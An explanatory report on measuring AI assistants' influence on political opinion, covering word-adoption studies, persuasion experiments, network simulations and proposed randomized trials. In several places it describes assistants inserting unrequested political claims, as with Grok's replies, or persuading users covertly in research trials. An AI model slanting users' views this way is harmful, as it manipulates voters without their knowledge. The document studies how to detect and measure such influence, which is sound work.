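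The change was sudden, and users had not asked for the content, so selection bias would be less of a problem than usual. But no study seems to have measured its effect on opinion, and doing so would have been difficult. That same week, the first white South African refugees arrived in the United States, and President Trump said they were fleeing genocide. Any change in X users' views could have come from that news, or from posts on the subject by Elon Musk, who owns X.

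It isn't obvious which way Grok's replies would have moved people. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reproduces a reply to a question about the television channel HBO. Grok answered the question, then added that some people cite attacks on farms as evidence of genocide, but that courts and experts attribute them to general crime.

Most of Grok's public replies also reach very few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March 7 to May 28, 2025, which includes the episode. The median reply had only 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers. News coverage of the malfunction probably reached far more people than most of the replies did.

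Less noticeable changes may last much longer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared what Grok 3 wrote about abortion in February 2026 with what Grok 4.3 wrote in July. It scored the answers on a scale where 0 is the most anti-abortion position and 5 is neutral. Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users scored 9.2, while Grok 4.3's scored between 3.9 and 4.7. Both versions adapted their answers to conservative users' views. The change disappeared from the overall average when refusals to answer were counted as neutral.

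A difference like this between releases could be a better natural experiment than an outage, because people keep using the assistant and the change can last for months. The audit measured only the model's answers, so to measure the effect on users, researchers would need to survey the same Grok users before and after the update, along with users of an assistant that had not changed.

### Finding words that models overuse

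Researchers can also look for traces of assistants in the words people use. To find which words to look for, they have a model polish texts written before ChatGPT existed. Words that are much more common in the polished versions are ones the model uses unusually often. One of the strongest examples was "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT often used instead of "explore" or "examine".

Next, researchers estimate how common each word would have been without the model. The simplest way is to extend the trend from earlier years. Suppose a word appeared in 10 of every 10,000 scientific abstracts in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 12 in 2022. The trend gives 13 for 2023. If the word actually appears in 60, the excess is 47. If AI editing caused all of that excess, AI edited at least 47 of every 10,000 abstracts. The true number would be higher, since most edited abstracts wouldn't contain that word.

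Researchers can estimate how much AI-assisted writing a body of text contains without deciding who wrote each document. This avoids relying on AI detectors, which systematically mistake the work of non-native English speakers for a model's, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Its analysis of more than a million scientific papers found a steady rise in AI-assisted writing, with the most in computer science. It also found that models had modified up to 24% of the content in other kinds of text, including corporate press releases, job advertisements and UN communications.

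These figures measure how much text assistants help to produce. A scientist who pastes in an abstract polished by an assistant and containing "delve" may never use the word herself, so researchers studied speech to see whether people were adopting such words.

### Unscripted speech

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues first found the pattern in academic talks on YouTube (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024). They have now analysed about 360,000 of these talks. Because speakers often read such talks from notes, the researchers turned to podcasts, and have since extended the data to April 2026. They kept only episodes with at least two speakers taking turns, and trained a classifier to recognize spontaneous speech from the audio. This left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours.

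They used a *synthetic control* instead of extending a straight line. For "delve", this is a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, chosen because the mix followed the same trend as "delve" before November 2022. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below that mix.

| Type of podcast | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
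|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all types | +9% | −35% |

The 44% figure has an interval from 22% to 63%, while the 9% for all podcasts is only a weak upward tendency. In sports podcasts, use of "delve" fell slightly. The pattern in science and technology podcasts extends to other words. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common after its release, 13 of them by more than chance would easily explain. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common.

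Use of "delve" began to fall around mid-2024, when people were starting to recognize it as a sign of AI writing. Newer models also use it less. An evaluator who looked only for "delve" in 2026 would wrongly conclude that assistants had stopped influencing speech. Evaluators may need a new list of words for each new model, and attributing a word to one product becomes harder as people spread across several assistants.

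### Scripts, fashion and imitation

Scripts are the most serious alternative explanation. The classifier judged about 12 minutes from the middle of each episode, but the researchers counted an episode if the word appeared anywhere in it. A host could read out an introduction drafted by ChatGPT ("today we delve into...") and then talk freely for an hour. If one episode in ten had such an introduction, those episodes alone would produce the whole 44% rise if they became 5.4 times as likely to contain "delve", which is plausible for text from a model that overuses the word. The later fall below the old level is harder to explain this way, and suggests that speakers were avoiding the word.

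A fashion that began before ChatGPT's release is unlikely to explain the rise of the words it uses unusually often. Yakura and colleagues tested this by treating each of 28 earlier months as ChatGPT's release date, and found that use of the words did not accelerate on average after those dates. The words also have no obvious connection to AI as a subject, unlike "prompt", which people now say more often because they write prompts.

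Speakers may also have learned the words from each other or from articles that ChatGPT helped write, and the podcast data can't separate these routes from the effect of talking to ChatGPT. An estimate of the total effect doesn't need to separate them, because it should include spillover, such as a word passing from a user to her colleagues. The recordings capture this spillover without requiring access to anyone's private messages.

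The researchers tested direct influence with an experiment on 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game by text with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 participants had noticed anything about its choice of words. So people can pick up words from a chatbot without realizing it, at least for a few minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether they would keep using them a month later.

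### What readers think a writer believes

AI help can also change what a writer seems to believe. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,939 British writers in total. In the main study, 1,501 writers rated their agreement with each of three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about it. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the resulting 10,008 paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

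With AI help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 0–100 scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more knowledgeable, more cheerful and better educated. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme, yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Warning them about the distortion had no detectable effect on how often they edited the AI paragraphs or preferred the AI version.

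Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help. The exaggeration fell by more than half when the model wrote several drafts and the one predicted to distort the writer's position least was chosen, but writers liked the result less. People seem to value sounding confident, and readers associate confidence with strong views.

The distortion also affects readers. In a follow-up with 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human-written ones. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs that most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable for those that changed it least. If Ruth had asked an assistant to write her message to the family chat, her niece might have thought Ruth felt strongly about the tax, and that impression might have influenced the niece more than the $40 did.

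### From words to views

Researchers who use public posts to track opinion could easily mistake this distortion for a change in opinion. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, scored millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum by how closely their vocabulary resembled that of liberal or conservative speeches in Congress. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The shift moved the median user on each side into the most extreme 30% of that side. The researchers' tests suggest that the 2022 midterms, held three weeks before the release, don't explain the change.

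This is the closest any of these natural experiments comes to measuring opinion, but it is hard to tell how much the commenters' own views changed. The shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed the strongest signs of AI help. Comments that a model had probably helped to write tended to echo the post they were answering. The results of Röttger and colleagues show how a person's text could become more extreme while her opinion stayed the same. Reddit comments also became less hostile after ChatGPT's release, including those the researchers classified as written by people. This is better evidence that people changed their own behaviour.

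AI help doesn't always exaggerate writers' views, so no simple correction would recover what they really think. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a study in which extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. Röttger's writers had to state a position before the model wrote anything, which may explain the difference.

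A new word is also easier to adopt than a new opinion. Someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't have to give up a belief. In the podcast researchers' experiment, one short game raised use of the chatbot's word by about 36 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden arguments in the trial by Velez and colleagues moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The scales differ, but if people adopted an assistant's opinions as readily as its words, the effect in that trial should have been much larger.

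A factual mistake might be a more useful trace than a word that assistants favour, because people who repeat a mistake usually believe it. Suppose assistants told people that the library tax would cost $45 instead of $40, and no other source had made that mistake. Researchers could then count how often "$45" appeared in letters to the newspaper and at public meetings. They would learn how far the assistants' answer had spread, including to people who had never used an assistant, but not how many votes it changed.

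## From individual effects to an estimate for a population

Usage records show how often assistants discuss a subject, and experiments show how far such conversations change people's minds. To estimate the effect on a whole population, an evaluator has to multiply these figures together with two others:

average shift = share reached × effect on those reached × share that persists × factor for spread

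Suppose a slanted assistant discusses the library tax with 10% of the voters in Ruth's county and raises support among them by 5 percentage points. Half of that increase lasts until polling day, and talk with friends and relatives adds a fifth. The average shift across all the county's voters is 0.10 × 5 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.3 points, which is 30 votes in a county with 10,000 voters. With the evidence available for real assistants, the estimate for a single ballot question could be anywhere from a few hundredths of a point to several points.

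An evaluator can use logs and surveys to estimate the share of people reached, randomized experiments to estimate the effect, and follow-up surveys to estimate how much of it persists. The factor for spread has the least support, because no published trial seems to have measured how the opinions of assistant users' friends and relatives change. The evaluator has to use a value from studies of voter turnout instead.

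The estimate has to use the assistant's effect on the people it actually reaches, who may differ from the people in a survey experiment. Suppose a fifth of voters follow politics closely. The assistant reaches half of them and moves those it reaches by 1 point, while it reaches 5% of other voters and moves those by 4 points. The average shift across all voters is 0.26 points. An experiment on a random sample of voters would find an average effect of 3.4 points, and multiplying that by the 14% of voters reached gives 0.48 points, nearly twice the right answer.

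### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a two-step process in which a person must receive a message and then accept it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that most AI research measures only acceptance. They tried to measure both steps and to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning.

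For the second step, they ran two survey experiments with about 10,400 people in total. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at once and about 5 points five weeks later. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive. (Newer models have since pulled ahead. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, AI raised support by half as much again as a short video.)

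For the first step, the researchers estimated what it costs to get someone to talk to a political chatbot. They advertised one on Meta's platforms, then again with an offer of $1 for taking part, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific. For comparison, they estimated the cost of unskippable YouTube video ads.

| Method | Cost per conversation or ad view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
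|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta ads | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper here only because of the third column. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because field experiments on campaigning often find minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all, although they noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less willingly than people recruited through Prolific.

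If ads kept 14% of their survey effect, the median answer, a YouTube ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Ads would be cheaper than every chatbot method if they kept just over 2%. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14%, its cheapest method would cost over $340 per persuaded voter. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether ads or chatbots are cheaper.

The finding about scale depends less on these assumptions. Fewer than 1% of people who saw the Meta ad offering payment sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, with a 5-point effect, 57,000 votes.

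A company that already runs a popular assistant can reach users without buying ads, but those users seldom raise the subject. In the universal basic income (UBI) trial by Velez and colleagues, four in ten people with the slanted assistant never saw it mention UBI. The company could have the assistant argue more openly, but users might not like the result. When the researchers replayed 437 opening messages to an assistant instructed to persuade openly, a model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the new replies 0.41 SD lower than the restrained ones.

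### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on political ads, misinformation and AI propaganda, argues that researchers focus too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message that reaches a huge audience therefore usually has more influence than a very persuasive one that reaches few people.

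The evidence on assistants fits this argument. On the platform in the UBI trial, economic problems came up 45 times as often as abortion. The share of Claude conversations about elections rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day. By contrast, none of the changes to models and instructions that Hackenburg's team tested in Britain even doubled the effect of a conversation.

Even the most striking recent result on persuasiveness is modest by comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by 12.9, about 1.6 times as far. The AI's largest advantage was in fundraising, where it was more than three times as effective as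 professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

The influence of assistants may not stay small. More people use them each year, including for news. Training can also make models more persuasive, although *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that making models larger helps less and less, at least for single messages. The debaters' result suggests that the AI's speed matters more than its eloquence. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A company could use that speed in a long conversation that the user wants to have, but not easily in a passing remark.

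Velez and colleagues say that an average effect as small as the one in their trial could matter in a close election. California's minimum-wage proposition, described earlier, lost by less than 2 percentage points.

### How long shifts last and whether they add up

If someone asks an assistant about the library tax in September, the effect on their vote depends on how much of the assistant's influence remains in November. Estimates of how much remains vary even within one experiment. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's effect on an average of three five-point scales remained after five weeks, compared with less than 40% of its effect on the share of people who supported in-state tuition. To predict votes, an evaluator should use the figure for the share of supporters where one exists.

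Results from research on partisan media are similarly uneven. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), people read or watched pieces from Fox News or MSNBC about breaking up big technology companies, then chose which of nine companies regulators should break up. An MSNBC video added 0.49 companies to the average list at first and 0.23 a week later, about half as much. The effect of Fox articles had almost disappeared after a week, while the effect of MSNBC articles seemed to grow from 0.17 to 0.24. These differences may be mostly noise, because only 38% of the people who read articles and 54% of those who watched videos took the second survey.

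Changes in opinion may also fade quickly at first and then hold steady. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), cited by Baum and colleagues, found that about half the effect of newspaper opinion pieces disappeared within ten days and the rest remained after a month. If assistants' effects follow the same pattern, a forecast based on a two-week follow-up would underestimate how much persuasion lasts, and repeated conversations could have a larger lasting effect.

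The cumulative effect of repeated conversations depends on how often they happen. Suppose each conversation moves a person by the same amount and the effect halves every four weeks, roughly as in the pilot by Velez and colleagues. For someone who has one conversation a week, the total effect will level off at about six times that of a single conversation, because by then each week's fading cancels the new gain. People in the UBI trial averaged only 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks. At that pace, the total would level off slightly below the effect of one conversation, which may be why the weekly surveys showed no growth.

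The assumption that each repetition works as well as the first is doubtful, and testing it takes a very large trial. Baum and colleagues gave some people an article about marijuana in each of two weeks and others only in the second. Their estimate of the effect of two Fox articles ranged from about minus five times to nearly six times the effect of one. They calculated that a trial would need more than 11,000 people even if it had only three groups and the second article worked as well as the first. If the second article added less, as they think likely, the trial would need even more people.

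Epstein, Newland and Tang report in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* that repeated exposure to biased content produced increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. Their 1,488 participants were undecided voters using simulations of Google search, X and Alexa, so the result may not apply to people with firmer views or to an assistant that mentions a subject once a month.

### A worked range for one ballot question

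Suppose the main AI assistants all favored the same side of one ballot question during the two months before a vote, and every US adult could vote on it. The table gives a low, middle and high value for each term. "Measured" means researchers measured the figure for AI assistants or chatbots, though not for this question. "Assumed" means the figure comes from something other than AI assistants or chatbots, or combines figures from different groups of people.

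| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults reached | 3% (measured) | 8% (measured) | 25% (assumed) |
| Effect on those reached | 0.068 SD (measured) | 0.14 SD (measured) | 0.36 SD (measured) |
| Share that persists | 0.2 (measured) | 0.4 (measured) | 0.6 (measured) |
| Factor for spread | 1 (assumed) | 1.3 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) |
| **Average shift in opinion** | **0.0004 SD** | **0.006 SD** | **0.16 SD** |
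| **Change in support** | **0.02 points** | **0.3 points** | **9 points** |

For the share of adults reached, 3% is roughly the share who used a chatbot for suggestions about how to choose a candidate in the 2026 midterms, and 8% is the share who used one for any election information. Both overestimate the share reached, because many of those people would not have asked about this particular question. Half of adults have ever used a chatbot, and the 25% assumes that the assistant argues its side to half of them, as it did in the UBI trial.

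The three effects, all from that trial, are the effect of hidden persuasion on people who received it, the same effect among people with a recent opening for it, and the effect of one open conversation. The low figure already includes some fading, because the trial measured it at the end of eight weeks. Multiplying it by the share that persists therefore counts part of the fading twice. Its interval runs from zero to 0.136 SD, so the true value could be close to zero.

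The persistence values are what remained after nine weeks in the social media pilot, a month in the British experiments, and three weeks in the pilot.

A spread factor of 1 means nobody passes the effect on. The middle value assumes that each user passes 30% of the effect to one other person, in line with the lower estimates for voters who share a home. The high value comes from Facebook's 2012 election reminder, which produced about twice as many extra votes among close friends as among the people who saw it. The factor could be below 1 if relatives react against what they hear.

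The last row converts SDs into votes using the open conversation in the UBI trial, where 0.36 SD corresponded to 21 percentage points on a yes/no question. The hidden persuasion in that trial moved about half as many people per SD, so the changes in support could be half as large as those in the last row.

The high result is about 400 times the low one, and the share reached contributes most to that gap. With the other terms at their middle values, raising the share from 3% to 25% multiplies the result by eight. The range for the effect multiplies it by five, and the ranges for persistence and spread by three each. The range for spread might need to be wider, because Facebook's 2010 figures would put the spread factor at nearly 6.

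The high case is also less plausible than any single value in it, because it combines the wide reach of an assistant that slips in remarks with the strong effect of a chatbot that argues openly, and no assistant has had both. If a quarter of adults received only hidden persuasion, the shift would be 0.25 × 0.068 × 3, or about 0.05 SD, without a further reduction for fading. That is less than a third of the high result, but still about 3 points.

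The middle case shows what follows if four uncertain values all happen to be near the middle of their ranges, so it isn't a best guess either. Publishing "0.3 points" alone would wrongly suggest that the evidence rules out an effect large enough to decide a close vote. A confidence interval from one of the trials would also be misleading, because it covers only chance variation within that trial and not uncertainty about whether the result applies to other people or topics. If the evaluator publishes a range and lists its assumptions, a reader who disagrees with one value can replace it and recalculate.

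### Shifts that cancel out

The accounting gives an average, and an assistant can change many opinions without changing it if the changes cancel out. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots can persuade people in either direction.

In the UBI trial, the assistant argued against each participant's own view, so the raw shifts in support partly cancelled. Velez and colleagues counted any movement toward the assistant's side as positive. Opponents moved 0.057 SD toward UBI and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. With equal numbers of each, a survey comparing average support would have shown a shift of less than 0.02 SD, about half the average movement toward the assistant's side.

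Shifts in the vote that cancel out nationally can still change who wins a district. Suppose an assistant tends to agree with its users, which adds 2 points to the Democratic vote in a Democratic-leaning district and 2 points to the Republican vote in a Republican-leaning one. The national vote is the same, but a challenger from the weaker party who would have won narrowly in either district now loses. Even where no result changes, neighbours whose political views have moved further apart may find it harder to agree on a library budget.

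Researchers can choose groups before the trial, such as supporters and opponents of the tax, and estimate the effect in each group, but they can't use an experiment to find out how much each person's opinion changed.

### Small biases in a simulated network

The spread factor summarizes everything that happens after a user talks to other people. To study what might happen in more detail, researchers have simulated networks of people who influence one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), the simulated people use AI to polish their posts, and the AI slightly changes the opinions those posts express.

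The researchers found this bias when they had nine language models improve people's posts on subjects such as feminism and climate change, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each original and rewritten post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Google's Gemma 3 model shifted posts toward "in favour" on every subject except atheism. The opinions a model stated when asked only roughly predicted how it edited. On atheism, for example, the models expressed favourable views but tended to make other people's posts less favourable.

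In the simulation, each person starts with an original opinion and updates it in every round:

new opinion = stubbornness × original opinion + (1 − stubbornness) × average opinion in contacts' posts

A person with a stubbornness of 1 never changes her mind, and one with a stubbornness of 0 adopts the average of what she reads. Each person sees her contacts' posts after any AI editing, so she responds to the edited opinions.

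Suppose everyone uses the AI and has a stubbornness of 0.3, and the average original opinion is 0.45. The AI moves every post a fifth of the way toward 0.70, so posts average 0.50 in the first round, a bias of 0.05. The average opinion after that round is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.50, or 0.485. People write their next posts from this new opinion, the AI moves those posts toward 0.70 as well, and the average opinion rises to about 0.505. It eventually settles near 0.53, a shift of about 0.08, or 1.6 times the original bias.

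If everyone is equally stubborn and contacts influence each other equally, this amplification has a simple formula. Writing *λ* (lambda) for stubbornness and *p* for the fraction of the way that the AI pulls each post:

amplification = (1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*) × *p*)

With *p* at 0.2, a stubbornness of 0.1 gives an amplification of 3.2. Raising stubbornness to 0.6 reduces amplification to 0.6, which means the network weakens the bias. The network amplifies the bias when stubbornness is below about 0.44 and weakens it above that.

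The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the biases they had measured for Gemma 3. They chose some users at random to be *adopters*, who put every post through the AI, and ran the simulation for 100 rounds. The more adopters there were, the further the long-run average opinion moved in the direction of the bias. The shift was largest when users weren't stubborn, original opinions were almost evenly split, and the AI favoured the smaller side. With 60% of users as adopters, the shift reached up to 8.9 times the bias that the AI introduced in a single round of editing.

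These results show which conditions make a small bias grow, but not how large the effect would be in a real population. Nobody measured how stubborn the Twitter users were, and a round doesn't correspond to a day or a month. In the simple formula, an amplification of nearly 9 requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning that at least 90% of a person's opinion comes from other people's posts. Real adopters also wouldn't use AI for every post, and readers might discount text that sounds machine-written.

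An evaluator shouldn't use 8.9 as the spread factor, because it is the largest value from a range of invented populations. It also compares a shift in opinion with a bias in posts, whereas the spread factor compares the total effect on everyone with the effect on the assistant's own users.

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, used language models instead of the equation to simulate people. They ran 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. The simulated people exchanged views for seven rounds and, in some versions, also consulted an AI. Giving the AI a profile of the person increased its influence if it had instructions to agree or disagree. A neutral AI had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed ones, and Grisold and Schneider suggest this is because similar people would otherwise just reinforce each other's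 views.

They present these findings as hypotheses, because a language model playing a voter may be easier or harder to persuade than the real voter. Researchers could test the second hypothesis with real people by recording how much the members of several groups of friends agree, then giving a neutral assistant to some groups and not others.

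## Trials that providers could run and outsiders could check

An AI company already decides which users get a new model and when. If it made those choices at random and let outsiders survey the users affected, it could estimate its assistant's influence on opinion far better than anyone can from usage records. No AI company appears to have published such a trial. OpenAI's four-week study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind's study of personalization come closest, but both recruited participants specifically for the research, and neither set out to measure political views.

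### Randomizing a product that people already use

The simplest design is a long-term holdout. The company moves most users to a new model version but keeps a small random share, the *holdout group*, on the old one for several months. For an assistant with 100 million users, a 1% holdout is a million people. Comparing the groups shows what the new version changed, but not any slant that both versions share. The results also become harder to interpret over time, because the old model's knowledge goes out of date and people who find it worse may switch to a rival.

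In a regional rollout, the provider releases the new version to some towns or states before others, in random order. Neighbours then mostly have the same version, so comparing regions captures much of the effect that spreads between people. Change.org's delayed launch in Australia was similar, except that Australia was not chosen at random.

If everyone already has a feature, the company can randomly choose who sees a suggestion to use it. Suppose a banner reading "Questions about your ballot?" raises the share of users who ask about a measure from 5% to 8%, and asking shifts opinion by 0.14 SD. Average opinion would then differ between users who were shown the banner and those who weren't by only 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.004 SD. Detecting that difference would take survey answers from nearly 900,000 people in each group.

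Holdouts have a milder form of the same problem. Most users never ask about the subject under study, so their answers add only noise to the comparison.

### Ghost ads, and ghost replies

Advertisers found a way to deal with this. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, point out that sometimes 3% or less of the people in an advertising experiment see the ad. The older remedy was to show the control group a charity's ad, then compare the people who saw it with the people who saw the real ad. This stopped working when platforms began matching ads to people. In one of their examples, a platform shows ads for Christian Louboutin shoes to people who like fashion and ads for a sea-turtle charity to people who like nature, so the two audiences would buy different numbers of shoes even if neither ad had any effect.

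Ghost ads use the same idea as Facebook's lift studies. The platform enters the shoe ad in a simulated auction for each control user and logs a "ghost" ad whenever the shoe ad wins. Analysts can then compare people who saw the shoe ad with control users who would have seen it.

Google had to adapt the method because websites can reject an ad after the auction. Its version runs the simulation for both groups and compares the people in each group who are predicted to see the ad, whether or not they see it. Comparing actual viewers in one group with predicted viewers in the other would bring back selection bias, since any error in the prediction would affect only one group.

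Johnson and colleagues tried this in a two-week campaign for an online sports retailer. The simulation flagged 566,377 users, and the ads raised sales among them by 10.8%. An analysis that ignored the flags would have needed roughly 6 to 16 times as many people for the same precision. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) reports 432 experiments that used the method on Google's network, with an average of 4 million users each.

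An AI company could log ghost replies in the same way. When someone in either group asks about the library tax, software has both model versions answer the message in the background. The software tags the conversation if the answers differ under a rule fixed in advance, such as one that compares how many arguments they give for each side. The user sees only the reply from her assigned version. Analysts then compare tagged users in the two groups.

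Suppose 5% of users have a tagged conversation, and the new version shifts their opinions by 0.068 SD. That was the estimated effect on the people reached by hidden persuasion in the universal basic income (UBI) trial by Velez and colleagues. In a survey of all users, the average difference would be 0.0034 SD, and detecting it would take about 1.36 million answers from each group. A survey of tagged users alone would need about 3,400 from each group, or 1/400 as many.

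Assistants complicate the method partly because a model seldom gives the same answer twice. The software should therefore generate several replies from each version and tag a message only if replies differ more between versions than within each version.

Only a user's first tagged message gives a fair comparison, because after it people in the two groups have read different replies and may ask different questions. The retailer's trial had the same difficulty. Its campaign stopped showing ads to anyone who bought something, so later ads reached the two groups differently. With an assistant, even the first tagged message may not be fully comparable, since a chattier version could draw people into politics who would otherwise have asked only about recipes. Analysts can check for this by comparing the share of users in each group who were tagged. The retailer's trial passed a similar check, with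 70% of all users and 70.06% of flagged users assigned to the group that could see the ads.

Ghost replies can't fix the banner experiment, because nobody can tell which users without the banner would have responded to it. Ghost replies also miss everything that users pass on to other people and any influence that the tagging rule doesn't cover, such as a flattering tone over many conversations.

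### A protocol for one ballot measure

Suppose Ruth's library tax were a statewide measure, and a company had a new model ready eight weeks before the vote. The company could run two trials at once, one on towns to measure the total effect and one on individual users to measure the effect of the conversations themselves.

For the first trial, an outside team uses census commuting data to pick 400 towns where most people work and have friends nearby, leaving out suburbs that share a city. It pairs towns with similar past votes and similar use of the assistant. One town in each pair gets the new version and the other keeps the old one. The team publishes the pairs, then uses a state lottery number from a date announced in advance to decide which town gets the new version, so anyone can reproduce the assignment. Before the trial, the company assigns each account the version for the user's home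 town, and the account keeps that version if the user travels or moves.

A university survey centre contacts 100 registered voters in each town, whether or not they use the assistant, and asks about the tax before the release and again in the last week of the campaign. As in the earlier community trial example, surveying 100 people per town with a within-town correlation of 0.02 roughly triples the sample the trial needs. With 40,000 people in total, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.048 SD. It falls to 0.034 SD if answers to the first survey explain half the variation in the second.

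Interviewing more people in the same towns would help little. With 1,000 interviews per town instead of 100, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 0.048 to 0.041 SD. Spreading the original 40,000 interviews over 2,000 towns would lower it to 0.033 SD, if the state had that many suitable towns.

Even that is too coarse to detect the 0.006 SD shift in the middle case of the earlier ballot-question estimate. But because the draw assigns whole towns, the evaluator can also compare official vote counts, which include everyone who voted and don't rely on memory or honesty. Suppose that predictions from past elections typically miss a town's vote on the tax by 3 percentage points. With 200 towns on each side, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 points, and the smallest detectable effect is about 0.8 points. A shift of that size could decide many close votes, but the trial would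 still miss the middle case's shift of 0.3 points.

The second trial takes place elsewhere in the state. About 140,000 users volunteer, and the company gives a random half of them the new version. If 5% have a tagged conversation, each group has about 3,500 people to compare. Users have to volunteer before the company assigns the versions, because otherwise the version they got could affect who agrees to take part.

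### Linking answers to versions without exposing conversations

The town trial doesn't require linking survey responses to anyone's account, because the survey centre knows where each respondent lives and the published list shows which version that town received.

The individual trial does need to link the company's records to survey answers, and a third party such as a national statistics office could do this. Each volunteer gets a random code in the app and enters it in the survey. The company sends the statistics office one line per code, giving the assigned version and the date of the first tagged conversation, if there was one. The survey centre sends the office each code with the survey answers. The office joins the two files, deletes the codes and lets researchers run the planned analysis on its computers. The company doesn't learn how anyone answered, and no outsider reads a conversation.

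A tag still reveals that someone asked about the tax, so the consent form has to say so. The company should also send the final survey to some volunteers without a tag, or receiving an invitation would reveal that a volunteer had asked about the tax.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

Before the draw, the researchers publicly register the pairs of towns, the survey questions, the tagging rule, the main outcome and the smallest effect they can detect. The company agrees in writing that the researchers will publish whatever they find and that it will stop the trial early only for reasons listed in the registration.

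In the registration, the researchers also name the main outcome, which is the difference in the official vote, and set the threshold for a warning at 1 percentage point.

| Difference in the vote (95% interval) | Reading |
|---|---|
| 1.4 points (0.8 to 2.0) | Warning, because the estimate is above 1 point and the interval excludes zero |
| 0.7 points (0.1 to 1.3) | Unsettled, because the effect is probably real but could be on either side of the bar |
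| 0.2 points (−0.4 to 0.8) | No warning, because the interval rules out an effect of 1 point |

Without the bar, a company could report the second result as "no large effect" and a critic could report it as proof of manipulation. Having a single main outcome matters too, because if the researchers registered five independent warning signs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 23% of trials would produce at least one false alarm. They could still report other results as secondary, such as whether towns that favoured the tax and towns that opposed it moved further apart.

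A warning would be a good reason to delay the release elsewhere and examine the new version's answers, but it wouldn't prove harm. If the old version had overstated the cost of the tax, the new one might have changed votes by giving the correct figure.

### Experimenting on people who haven't agreed

For a week in January 2012, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University hid some of the positive or negative posts in the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether this changed the emotional tone of what those people wrote. It changed about one word in a thousand. Although the effect was small, the public was upset when the study came out in 2014 because nobody had asked the users. Facebook had relied on its terms of use for consent, and the journal published a note of concern about this.

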